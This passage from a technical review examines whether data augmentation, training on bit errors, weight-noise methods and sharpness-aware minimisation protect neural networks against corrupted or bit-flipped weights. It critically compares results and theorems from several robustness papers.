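Even the multi-step attack seems to miss much worse changes, so good accuracy under it shows only that this particular search found no harmful change. When Zhang and colleagues let the attack move 100 weights by at most 0.0005 each, a total length of at most 0.005, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12.8 percent and the trained one's to 21.7 percent. Yet when the attack could move any weights by a total length of 0.02, the ordinary network's accuracy was still 94.0 percent. The larger budget includes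 every change that the smaller one permits, so either the wider search failed badly or the changes to 100 weights were larger than stated.

Corrupting one part of a network during training does little to protect the other parts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an English-Vietnamese translation model, with attacks on 100 weights. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

| Layers corrupted in training | No attack | Attack on any layer | Attack on last decoder layer |
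|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 30.7 | 17.4 |
| Last decoder layer only | 31.2 | 12.3 | 30.0 |

Training with corrupted weights in the last layer protects that layer best, but the model does slightly worse than an ordinary one when an attack can target other layers.

### Training on random bit errors

A bit flip can change a weight far more than these methods allow for. In the 8-bit example used earlier, flipping a single sign bit moves one weight by 0.5, which is longer than the change of length 0.2 that Sun and colleagues spread over a whole network. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, therefore train on the flips themselves:

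1. Clip every weight to the range from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$.
2. Convert the weights to 8-bit integers.
3. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the gradient.
4. Flip each stored bit with probability $p$, run the same batch again, and compute the gradient of the damaged network.
5. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original, undamaged weights.

Each batch gets a fresh set of random flips. Flipping starts only after the loss falls below a threshold, because flips at the start of training can stop the network from learning.

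Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used SimpleNet, an image classifier with 5.5 million weights. Every network, including the ordinary one, was trained with AutoAugment and Cutout. AutoAugment applies combinations, chosen by an automated search, of operations such as rotation, translation and colour changes. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, much as random erasing does. The table shows accuracy in percent, converted from the reported error rates and averaged over 50 random sets of flips.

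| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 31.4 |
| Weight clipping | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| Weight clipping and random bit errors | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

With 1 percent of the bits flipped, clipping alone provides 25.0 of the 25.7 points that the full method gains over ordinary training. Training with simulated errors adds the other 0.7 points, and it adds 1.1 points when 1.5 percent of the bits are flipped.

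Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping helps by forcing the network to spread its computation across many weights. The training loss rewards confident predictions, which require large differences between the final scores. If no weight can be large, the network has to add up many small contributions, and losing any one of them matters less. Smaller weights do not reduce the relative size of the errors, because the integer format adapts to the range of the weights. To test their explanation, they trained a clipped network with label smoothing, which reduces the reward for confidence. With 1 percent of the bits flipped, its accuracy was 70.6 percent, compared with 86.9 percent without label smoothing, which fits their explanation.

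How weights are stored also affects how well a network tolerates corruption. Storing the ordinary network's weights as unsigned integers, fitting the range to each layer, and rounding to the nearest integer instead of down raised accuracy from 75.2 to 88.7 percent when 0.5 percent of bits were flipped. These changes hardly affected clean accuracy and require no simulated corruption.

The random flips also have to vary during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped network on one fixed pattern with 2.5 percent of the bits flipped, its accuracy was 92.6 percent under that pattern but 38.4 percent under new random patterns at the same rate. ROB also trains on a single corrupted copy, so it may share this weakness. Training on fresh flips also protected against errors measured on real memory chips, including one where the errors lined up in columns. With 1.08 percent of that chip's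 bits faulty, accuracy was 92.7 percent.

### Training on chosen bit flips

To defend against an attacker who chooses the flips, Stutz and colleagues replace the random errors in step 4 with the result of ten steps of their gradient-based search. Each update then takes about twelve passes through the network instead of two. They tested every network with a longer search of 100 steps, restarted it 80 times under different settings, and kept the worst result. The table shows the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The last two rows also include weight clipping.

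| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Weight clipping | 94.7 | 79.5 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 16.1 |
| Random bit errors | 94.6 | 85.3 | 66.1 | 45.8 | 19.6 |
| Chosen flips | 94.5 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 44.9 | 22.6 |

When 320 of the network's 44 million bits are flipped, a network trained on chosen flips has an error of 26.2 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for one trained the ordinary way. Training on chosen flips reduces clean accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points.

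Training on random bit flips does nearly as well as adversarial training, and slightly better at 160 and 480 flips. This is surprising, because random noise in training gives an image classifier little protection against adversarial images. Stutz and colleagues attribute the result to the large number of simulated errors. Flipping 2 percent of the bits means about 880,000 flips per batch, including 110,000 in sign bits, whereas their attacker can flip at most 640 bits. Random flips rarely produce the most damaging combination, but at that rate the network has to learn to tolerate many harmful ones.

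Training on chosen flips makes more difference on MNIST. Against 240 flips, accuracy was 9.9 percent after training with clipping, 18.8 percent with random errors and 58.3 percent with chosen flips. It rose to 68.8 percent when the simulated attacker tried to push every image into one class, which is often the easiest way to make a network fail. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on chosen flips kept 38.9 percent accuracy after 160 flips but only 2.3 percent after 240.

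These figures may overstate the protection, because the search does not reliably find the worst flips. On the clipped CIFAR-10 network, searching only the first layer found flips that caused an error of 60.8 percent. Searching every layer found flips that caused an error of only 35.2 percent, even though the same first-layer flips were available.

In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), by contrast, judged training on adversarial bit errors unpromising and proposed binarised weights instead, according to Stutz and colleagues. A binarised weight is stored in one bit, so a flip cannot turn a small weight into a huge one. He and colleagues reported that breaking a binarised ResNet-20 took 541 flips, but a later attack targeting particular classes needed only 35.

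The two findings on training may both be right, because Stutz and colleagues changed several things at once. The search from *Bit-Flip Attack* takes one to two seconds per round and flips only a few bits each time, so Stutz and colleagues considered it too slow to use in training. Their own search takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per step, regardless of how many bits it flips. All the networks they trained on chosen flips also had clipped weights, so the results do not show whether chosen flips would help without clipping.

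Their networks also used group normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from the current image. The more common batch normalisation uses statistics gathered from many images during training. After 160 flips from *Bit-Flip Attack*, a clipped network kept 85.2 percent accuracy with group normalisation but 10.5 percent with batch normalisation, a difference large enough that it could decide whether a defence appears to work. Sun and colleagues likewise found that batch normalisation was the most sensitive part of a ResNet-34, although *Bit-Flip Attack* damaged networks without changing the normalisation weights.

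This dispute also affects the Aegis paper, in which Wang and colleagues cite He and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training does not stop bit-flip attacks. If Stutz and colleagues describe the experiment correctly, He and colleagues trained networks on flipped weights, not on altered images. The experiment is then evidence about attack-simulating training, and later results count against it. It does not show that adversarial training on images fails to protect weights. Support for that claim has to come from the direct experiments by Dangarikar and Merkel, Tsai and colleagues, and Yoo and Yoon, all of which have serious limits.

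### Fault injection as augmentation

Stutz and colleagues remark that training on random bit errors resembles data augmentation, with the change applied to the weights instead of the image. Write $b$ for a random set of bit errors and leave out the loss on the undamaged network. The objective is then the augmentation objective given earlier, with $f(x;b(w))$ in place of $f(t(x);w)$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_b\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;b(w)),y\big).$$

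Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, base their method on an analogy with data augmentation. A network trained only on daytime scenes does badly at night, and the usual remedy is to add darkened images to its training. They treat hardware faults as another unfamiliar condition and add them to training too.

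Cavagnero and colleagues simulated brief errors in computation, such as those caused by a neutron striking a chip. Earlier experiments with particle beams had shown that one such error can corrupt a block, a line or a scattering of values in a convolutional layer's output. They injected these patterns into the outputs of randomly chosen layers while training a ResNet-44, about 3.75 million times in all. They used these larger patterns because, in their experience, single flipped bits made no difference to training. The injections lengthened training from about 50 minutes to 70.

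On CIFAR-10, the share of faults that caused a wrong prediction fell from over 37.5 percent to 3.7 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy. This result reflects the combined effect of fault injection and two design changes: capping each neuron's output at 6, and applying the cap before normalisation instead of after it. The cap alone should block many faults, since the most harmful ones usually produce very large values. The stored weights stay intact throughout, so these faults are not parameter corruption as defined here.

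Augmentation and training on bit errors have objectives of the same form, but training on one kind of corruption does not necessarily protect against the other. Stutz and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also flipped bits in the images and in the activations, the values passed between layers. The table gives accuracy in percent for four networks, all with clipped weights.

| Bit errors in training | No errors | 1% in weights | 0.5% in images | 0.5% in activations |
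|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Weights | 95.4 | 93.6 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Weights and images | 94.5 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 74.2 |
| Activations | 94.6 | 92.0 | 78.1 | 89.8 |

Each kind of training helps mainly against its own kind of error. Adding corrupted images to the training data raised accuracy on corrupted images by 13 points but lowered accuracy under weight errors by about one point, and most of that drop was a loss of clean accuracy. Training on corrupted activations did not help against corrupted weights either. This is evidence against one way augmentation might have worked in the Aegis experiment, which is that training a classifier on unusual hidden values also makes it more accurate on those that flipped weights produce.

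The test has limits. Flipped bits in an image look like scattered noise, not like a rotated or partly erased picture. Clipping had also left only two points to gain under weight errors, so a small benefit would be hard to see. The weight errors were random, and nobody ran the same comparison with deliberately chosen bit flips.

### How augmented networks fared

The next table shows the most informative comparisons. The ResNet-34 results are from Sun and colleagues, the ResNet-101 results from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Stutz and colleagues, whose corruption-trained networks also had clipped weights. All figures are accuracy in percent. The last column compares ordinary and corruption-trained networks on intact weights.

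| Network and dataset | Augmentation in ordinary training | Corruption | Ordinary | Trained on corruption | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | Cropping, mirroring | Gradient-based, length 0.2 | 71.4 | 87.9 | 94.3 → 96.1 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | None listed | Gradient-based, length 0.2 | 49.7 | 88.2 | 94.5 → 96.3 |
| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment, Cutout | 1% random flips | 68.0 | 93.6 | 95.7 → 95.4 |
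| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment, Cutout | 320 chosen flips | 8.8 | 73.8 | 95.1 → 94.5 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | AutoAugment, Cutout | 160 chosen flips | 0.2 | 38.9 | 63.2 → 62.2 |

The SimpleNet rows are the most useful for judging augmentation. AutoAugment and Cutout include rotation, translation and something close to random erasing, so they cover much of what Saragih and colleagues used, and here they were used to train the whole network instead of only a few added classifiers. Still, 160 chosen flips reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to chance. The ResNet-34's augmentation was milder and only shifted images by up to four pixels and mirrored them. Zhang and colleagues list no augmentation for CIFAR-10, but they may well have used the same kind, because their ordinary network's clean accuracy is so close to the ResNet-34's.

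These comparisons show how much vulnerability remains after augmentation. They don't show how much augmentation removed, because none of the three papers reports a network trained without it. For example, augmentation could raise the number of chosen flips needed to ruin SimpleNet from 20 to 100, which would matter to a defender. The table would look the same, however, because SimpleNet would be at chance after 160 flips with or without augmentation.

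Augmentation and corruption training can be combined with little loss of clean accuracy. The SimpleNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks trained on corruption all kept their augmentation, and they lost between 0.3 and 1.1 points of clean accuracy in the comparisons above. Training with the small changes that Sun and colleagues used raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points over a network that already had augmentation. They found that this gain grows with the size of the simulated change up to a point and then reverses, which may be why training on full bit flips lowers accuracy.

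## Rewriting an input perturbation as a weight perturbation

The experiments on whole networks do not compare training with and without augmentation, so the argument that augmentation protects against corrupted weights is partly theoretical. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, so a change in the sum could come from the inputs or the weights. If every corrupted weight has the same effect as some altered image, a network that classifies those altered images correctly should also tolerate the corrupted weights.

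### One neuron, several images

Take a neuron with two inputs, weights $w=(1,-2)$ and input $x=(3,1)$. Its output is $3-2=1$. Changing the input by $\delta=(0.1,-0.2)$ raises the output to 1.5. Leaving the input alone and changing the weights by $a=(0.15,\,0.05)$ does the same:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = 1 + w\cdot\delta = 1.5, \qquad (w+a)\cdot x = 1 + a\cdot x = 1.5.$$

The later layers receive 1.5 in both cases, so they produce the same output. But the match does not hold for every input. For a second input, $(1,3)$, the input change adds 0.5 again, because $w\cdot\delta$ does not depend on the image, while the weight change adds only 0.3. For $(1,-3)$ the weight change adds nothing. A different weight change, $(0.125,\,0.125)$, would add 0.5 for both of the first two inputs but only 0.25 for $(1,1)$. A corrupted network uses the same wrong weights for every image, so the input change that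 matches their effect differs from one image to the next.

A network that tolerates every small change to every image can still be protected, even though each image needs a different matching change, but training must have covered all of these changes. The shortest matching input change always points along $w$, because the neuron's output changes fastest in that direction. Random alterations mostly miss this direction. A longer change in another direction can have the same effect on this neuron, but it will usually disturb the neighbouring neurons too.

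### Alterations that match one weight change for all images

Some alterations do correspond to a single weight change for every image. Raising all the inputs by 10 percent has the same effect as raising all the weights by 10 percent. More generally, if an alteration multiplies the image by a fixed matrix $T$, then

$$w\cdot(Tx) = (T^{\top}w)\cdot x \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The five alterations that Saragih and colleagues used are nearly all of this kind once the angle and other random settings are fixed. Rotation, translation, scaling and blur make each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, and erasing a rectangle to black multiplies its pixels by zero. Erasing to another colour also requires a change to the neuron's bias. Training on rotated images is therefore equivalent to training on upright images with rotated weights in the first layer. The equivalence is exact if the layer gives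 every pixel its own weight. A convolutional layer reuses one small filter across the whole image, so there may be no filter weights that reproduce the effect of the alteration.

In this sense, generic augmentation already trains a network on perturbed weights, which is a better argument for it than the one-image match. But these perturbations are very different from bit flips. Rotation changes most of the first layer's weights together and none of the weights in later layers, whereas a bit flip changes a single weight in any layer.

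For a first layer with fewer neurons than pixels, one can usually work out which alteration would match a flip. Suppose the weight from pixel $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by $a$. The matching image is

$$x + a\,x_j\,p,$$

where $p$ is a pattern that raises the output of neuron $i$ by one and leaves the layer's other neurons unchanged. The flip acts like a fixed pattern laid over every image, stronger when pixel $j$ is brighter. Rotating or blurring an image does not produce anything like that.

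*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) uses matrices in a similar way for a hidden layer's values. Its theorem assumes that labels stay constant near each training example, and links flatness at a minimum of the loss to robustness against changes in the layer's values. The theorem averages over matrices that mix all of these values, so it doesn't address single weights either.

### Training on weight noise to protect against damaged images

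Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, wanted networks that cope with noise, fog and other damage to images. They express a change to the input as a factor on each weight:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = (w\circ\xi)\cdot x, \qquad \xi_k = 1 + \frac{\delta_k}{x_k},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. In the example above the factors are 1.033 and 0.8, which turn the weights into $(1.033,\,-1.6)$ and the output into 1.5. These factors also fit only one image: for $(1,3)$ they add 1.23 instead of 0.5. And when an input is zero there is no factor to find, so a speck of noise on a black pixel has no counterpart among the weights.

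To get from one image to many, Trinh and colleagues prove that for each kind of damage $g$ there is a single set of factors $\xi_g$ that satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}\big(w;\,g(S)\big) \le \mathcal{L}\big(w\circ\xi_g;\,S\big) + \frac{C_g}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the training set and $C_g$ is a constant. This limits the average loss on damaged images without matching any individual prediction. The proof covers simple layered networks and assumes that the loss is convex near the current weights, which they expect at the end of training but not necessarily before. Their formula for $\xi_g$ divides by the gradient of the training loss. That gradient is close to zero at the end of training, so the factors could be enormous just where the convexity assumption is most plausible.

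The training method, DAMP, splits each batch of images into several parts, and for each part it multiplies every weight by a fresh random factor with mean 1. It computes the gradients with these noisy weights, averages them, and updates the original weights. This takes about as long as ordinary training. The table shows error rates in percent on ImageNet. ImageNet-C is the ImageNet version of CIFAR-10-C, and the last column gives the average error over nine altered or unusual test sets, including drawings and FGSM images. The comparison method is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and is also a form of multiplicative weight noise.

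| Network and augmentation | Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Nine test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| | DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| ViT-S/16, basic | Dropout | 28.7 | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| | DAMP | 23.8 | 55.6 | 72.2 |
| ViT-S/16, strong | Dropout | 20.3 | 44.7 | 62.4 |
| | DAMP | 20.1 | 43.2 | 60.7 |

With basic augmentation, DAMP lowers the average error of ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, by 7.5 points across the nine test sets. The gain is only 1.7 points with strong augmentation, which combines RandAugment with MixUp, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. The smaller gain would make sense if weight noise and augmentation had partly the same effect, although the strongly augmented networks also trained for 500 passes instead of 200 and had less error left to remove. The transformer results with basic augmentation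 come from single runs.

If the two methods overlap, it is in how the network handles images. Trinh and colleagues tested their networks on altered images, not on corrupted weights. They also tried additive noise, which changes each weight by a random amount unrelated to its size, but it was only slightly better than ordinary training. Bit flips are additive in this sense because flipping a given bit changes a tiny weight by as much as a large one. The noise that helped most with images therefore resembles bit flips less than additive noise does.

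### A theorem in both directions

Yoo and Yoon tried to make the correspondence general. Let $J_w$ be the matrix of rates at which the network's outputs change with its weights, and $J_x$ the same for its inputs. The singular values of such a matrix measure how much it stretches changes in different directions, from the largest, $\sigma_{\max}$, to the smallest, $\sigma_{\min}$. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

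- **From weights to inputs.** For every image $x$ in the dataset and every weight change $a$ of length at most $\gamma$, some input change $\delta$ gives the same output, $f(x;\,w+a)=f(x+\delta;\,w)$, and its length is at most

$$\gamma\,\max_x \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_w)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}.$$

- **From inputs to weights.** For every image and every input change of length at most $\gamma$, some weight change gives the same output, and its length is at most

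$$\gamma\,\max_x \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_w)}.$$

The first part would let augmentation protect against weight changes, because if the loss is low for all images within the first radius, it is also low for all weight changes up to $\gamma$. The second part would let training with perturbed weights protect against altered images, as in DAMP.

In the two-input example, $J_w = x$ has length $\sqrt{10}$ and $J_x = w$ has length $\sqrt5$. The weight change has length 0.158, so the first part allows an input change of length up to $0.158\times\sqrt{2}=0.224$. This is exactly the length of $(0.1,-0.2)$.

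For a real network, the proof approximates both changes to first order, which is reasonable for small changes, and then solves $J_x\delta = J_w a$. The proof also needs both matrices to have full rank, which Yoo and Yoon justify with Sard's theorem. But Sard's theorem limits the set of exceptional outputs, not the set of exceptional inputs. A network that gave the same output over a whole region of images would satisfy the theorem and still have no matching input change there. The smallest singular value that Yoo and Yoon measured for $J_x$ was above zero, which is more reassuring.

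On CIFAR-100 they measured singular values from 4.55 to 52.56 for the weights and from 0.20 to 13.48 for the inputs. They consider these values moderate enough that the bounds are not loose. That is fair for the second part of the theorem, where the ratio is $13.48/4.55$, or about 3, but in the first part the ratio is $52.56/0.20$, or about 263. If a network classified every image correctly after any input change of length up to 1.74, the most that the 8/255 attack allows, the theorem would guarantee robustness only to weight changes of length up to 0.0066. The attacks by Sun and colleagues that cut a ResNet-34's accuracy to 71.4 percent had length 0.2.

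Augmentation falls far short of producing that hypothetical network. The theorem requires low loss throughout a ball with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Rotating, shifting, scaling and blurring an image involve only a few parameters, so the altered images form a low-dimensional surface through the ball.

### A flipped sign bit

Take the 8-bit weight from earlier, which a sign flip shifted by −128 steps, from 5 to −123. To get the same effect by changing only the input $x$ that this weight multiplies, the input change has to satisfy

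$$5\,\delta = -128\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = -25.6\,x.$$

The brightness of a pixel at 0.5 would have to fall by 12.8, but it can fall by only 0.5 before the pixel is black, which is the most that random erasing can do. Darkening the pixel can match flips of the lowest bits. Changing the weight from 5 to 4, for example, has the same effect as darkening the pixel by 20 percent.

The figure of −25.6 exaggerates the difficulty, however, because the change can be spread across the neuron's other inputs. Suppose the neuron takes all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input, its weights are typically 20 steps in size, and the flipped weight multiplies a white pixel. Then it is enough to change every pixel by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness levels, in the direction that lowers the output. But all 784 changes must have the right sign, which random alterations almost never achieve.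 The changes must also leave the outputs of the layer's other neurons unaffected, which generally requires larger changes.

The general theorem allows for all of this, but the worst-case input change is too large to train against. If $w_{\max}$ is 0.5, a sign flip moves a weight by 0.504. With the CIFAR-100 singular values, the matching input change could have a length of up to 132. Two CIFAR images can be at most 55 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 111 if they run from −1 to 1. The ball around each image would therefore contain every possible image, and a network cannot give all of them the first image's label. The first-order approximation behind the theorem may also fail for a change this large.

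Most flips are much milder than the worst case. With 100 classes, the squared sensitivities of all the weights add up to at most $100\times 52.56^2$. Averaged over the roughly 2.2 million weights of a WideResNet-40-2, the network Yoo and Yoon used for their main CIFAR tests, this gives a typical sensitivity of at most 0.35. The same sign flip in a typical weight then needs an input change of length at most about 0.9. So the theory is more promising against random faults than against an attacker, who looks for unusually sensitive weights.

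These calculations also keep the image fixed while the weights change. ProFlip changes both, and its trigger and bit flips can reinforce each other. Tsai and colleagues' bound on the combined damage has a term for each change and a third term that multiplies the two changes together. The third term grows with the number of weights per neuron, so a network that tolerates each change separately may not tolerate both at once.

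### Worst-case weight changes as a partial substitute for adversarial training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network against small worst-case changes to its weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|a\|_2\le\rho} \mathcal{L}(w+a).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates the weight change that most increases the loss with one gradient step of length $\rho$. Sun and colleagues use the same step, but SAM minimises only the loss at the changed weights. Each update takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. A variant called ASAM allows larger changes to larger weights, and Trinh and colleagues show that it is nearly the same as DAMP with worst-case instead of random factors.

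SAM is meant to improve accuracy on ordinary test images, but it also makes models harder to fool with adversarial images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from a linear layer $Wx$. An input change $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the layer's output, and a weight change $A$ adds $Ax$. Later layers that learn to tolerate one of these changes may therefore also tolerate the other.

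They work this out for a toy problem with two classes. One feature is right most of the time and hard to alter, while $n$ others are each only weakly informative, with mean $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other. An attacker can easily push these weak features the wrong way. A robust classifier therefore relies more on the first feature, and Zhang and colleagues measure this by its weight relative to the sum of the others, $R$. If ordinary training gives $R_0$, then

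$$R_{\text{adversarial}} = \frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,R_0, \qquad R_{\text{SAM}} \approx \left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2\right)R_0,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to each input in the first case and the change to the weights in the second. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by less than 0.2 percent. The two limits are not in the same units, but SAM clearly needs much larger perturbations to get the same effect.

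The experiments support this. The table shows accuracy in percent for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. The attack is AutoAttack with a total change of length 32/255, which is mild compared with the $L_2$ attack in Yoo and Yoon, who allowed four times that length.

| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam optimiser | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, SGD optimiser | 76.5 | 11.4 |
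| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, length 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, length 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM raises both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. It is at best a partial substitute, since the mildest adversarial training in the table is 32.5 points more accurate than SAM under attack, though 4.4 points less accurate on clean data.

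Zhang and colleagues also report that SAM is far better than adversarial training on images with ordinary damage such as fog and snow, but the figures look wrong. They list an adversarially trained network as 84.5 percent accurate on clean images but 15.7 percent accurate on damaged ones, which is not far above guessing. The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested scored 80.9 percent on similar damage. If the column contains error rates, adversarial training did better than SAM. The ImageNet tests by Trinh and colleagues, in which SAM lowered error on ImageNet-C from 61.7 to 60.2 percent, are better evidence that it helps with damaged images.

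### Why the reverse may fail

DAMP and SAM both perturb weights during training and improve results on altered images. The claim about augmentation holds only if training on altered images improves results with corrupted weights. Success in one direction is weak evidence for success in the other, particularly when the measured ratio is about 3 one way and 263 the other.

The MNIST experiment by Tsai and colleagues supports even the first direction less than it seems to. Training against weight changes made a network slightly more robust to altered images, but the training loss also penalized the network's sensitivity to inputs, with the same coefficient as for weights. That input penalty may have caused the small gain on images.

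The theorem also suggests how adversarial training could protect a network against image changes but not weight changes. Suppose training halves the network's sensitivity to its inputs, $J_x$, and leaves its sensitivity to its weights, $J_w$, unchanged. The network then tolerates image changes twice as large. But a given weight change still affects the output as much as before, and the image change with the same effect is now also twice as large, so the network is no better protected against weight changes.

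In the two-input neuron, for example, halving the weights to $(0.5,\,-1)$ reduces the effect of the input change $(0.1,-0.2)$ from 0.5 to 0.25. The weight change $(0.15,\,0.05)$ still adds 0.5, but the output on intact weights is now 0.5 instead of 1, so the relative error doubles. If the integer format adjusted to the weights' smaller range, bit flips would shrink along with the weights and the relative error would stay the same. In both cases, the neuron is less sensitive to inputs but no better at withstanding corrupted weights.

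## Whether augmentation flattens the loss, and whether flatness protects weights

Augmentation might also protect weights even if flipped bits do not resemble altered images. It could lead training to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and a network there might better tolerate flipped bits. Both steps have some experimental support, but researchers measure flatness with weight changes far smaller than the flips that do most of the damage.

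### A theorem about the least flat solutions

Yoo and Yoon offer a proof of the first step. Let $b(w)$ be the distance that the weights $w$ can move in any direction without raising the training loss at all. Let $W$ be all the sets of weights with zero loss on the original images, and $W_{\text{aug}}$ those with zero loss on every augmented image. Their Theorem 2 is

$$\min_{w\in W} b(w) \;\le\; \min_{w\in W_{\text{aug}}} b(w).$$

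For the left side, they imagine a network that fits the training images perfectly and has some loss on every other image. By Theorem 1, which matches changes in the weights with changes in the image, even a tiny change to such a network's weights can raise its loss, so its radius is zero. For the right side, they assume that augmentation produces every image within some distance $\gamma_A$ of the original with positive probability density. A network with zero loss on all augmented images then has zero loss throughout that ball, and Theorem 1 converts the ball into a radius for the weights of at least

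$$\gamma_A \Big/ \max_x \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_w)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_x)}.$$

The singular values measured on CIFAR-100 give a divisor of about 263, so a ball of radius 0.5 guarantees a radius of only 0.0019 for the weights.

Even this small guarantee is doubtful. The theorem compares the least flat solution of each kind, and training may not find either. The divisor also depends on the weights. In a network whose neurons output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same. The second layer then tolerates only a tenth of the change it did before. Larger factors can make the radius arbitrarily small. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the right side of the inequality can therefore also get arbitrarily close to zero, and the inequality gives augmentation no advantage.

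The density assumption also fails, at least for generic augmentation. About ten numbers determine each altered image, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the altered images cover only a thin surface inside the ball.

Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel would satisfy the assumption but may not help much. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 5.5, so training would almost never include an image within 0.5 of the original. The proof requires low loss throughout the ball, and Yoo and Yoon's attacks show that their augmented networks don't meet this requirement. An attack limited to a distance of 0.5 fooled the AugMix network on 71 percent of images.

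### What the flatness measurements show

Yoo and Yoon checked the assumption by measuring how far augmented images lie from their originals. These distances don't show whether the images cover the ball, since the images could all lie in a few directions. The test also counts images that augmentation leaves unchanged, so training without any augmentation would get a perfect score. With PixMix, 0.11 percent of augmented CIFAR-100 images are within 0.01 of the original and 0.12 percent are within 0.5, so nearly all the images within 0.5 are practically copies.

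The flatness measurements are more useful. The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over three networks per method, alongside the share of nearby images on CIFAR-100. The same three flatness measures were also applied to adversarially trained networks. The PAC-Bayes measure is one divided by the tolerated noise in the weights, and local sharpness is the sensitivity to the most harmful small change. For all three measures, lower values mean a flatter minimum.

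| Training | Images within 0.5 of original | PAC-Bayes measure | Average loss with noisy weights | Local sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.3 |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.4 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.3 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.2 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.1 |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.8 |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix improve all three measures, which is fair evidence that some kinds of augmentation lead to flatter minima. But the table fits the proposed explanation poorly. PixMix produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix and still does better on two of the three measures. DeepAugment produces almost no nearby images and has by far the best PAC-Bayes value. StyleAug nearly doubles local sharpness, so augmentation does not guarantee a flatter minimum.

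Another explanation for the three successes is that the ordinary network was poorly trained. Its clean accuracy is 90.3 percent, while the three methods reach 95.6 to 95.8 percent. Sun and colleagues got 94.3 percent from a different network using only cropping and mirroring. If the three augmented runs included basic augmentation that the ordinary run lacked, part of the flattening may come from that basic augmentation. This would still be evidence for augmentation, but not for the particular methods in the table.

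Yoo and Yoon deliberately left out elementary augmentations, so they did not test rotation, translation, scaling, blur or random erasing on their own. On ImageNet, the benefit of AugMix nearly disappeared. The network trained with it had the same PAC-Bayes value as the ordinary network, and local sharpness fell only from 47.7 to 45.7.

### Randomness as a source of flatness

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, give an explanation that doesn't require augmented images to fill a ball. Training computes each update from a small batch of images, so the updates vary from batch to batch. Without augmentation, this variation fades as the network memorizes its training images. Fresh random alterations maintain the variation, and many researchers think noisy updates tend to push a network out of sharp minima and into flat ones.

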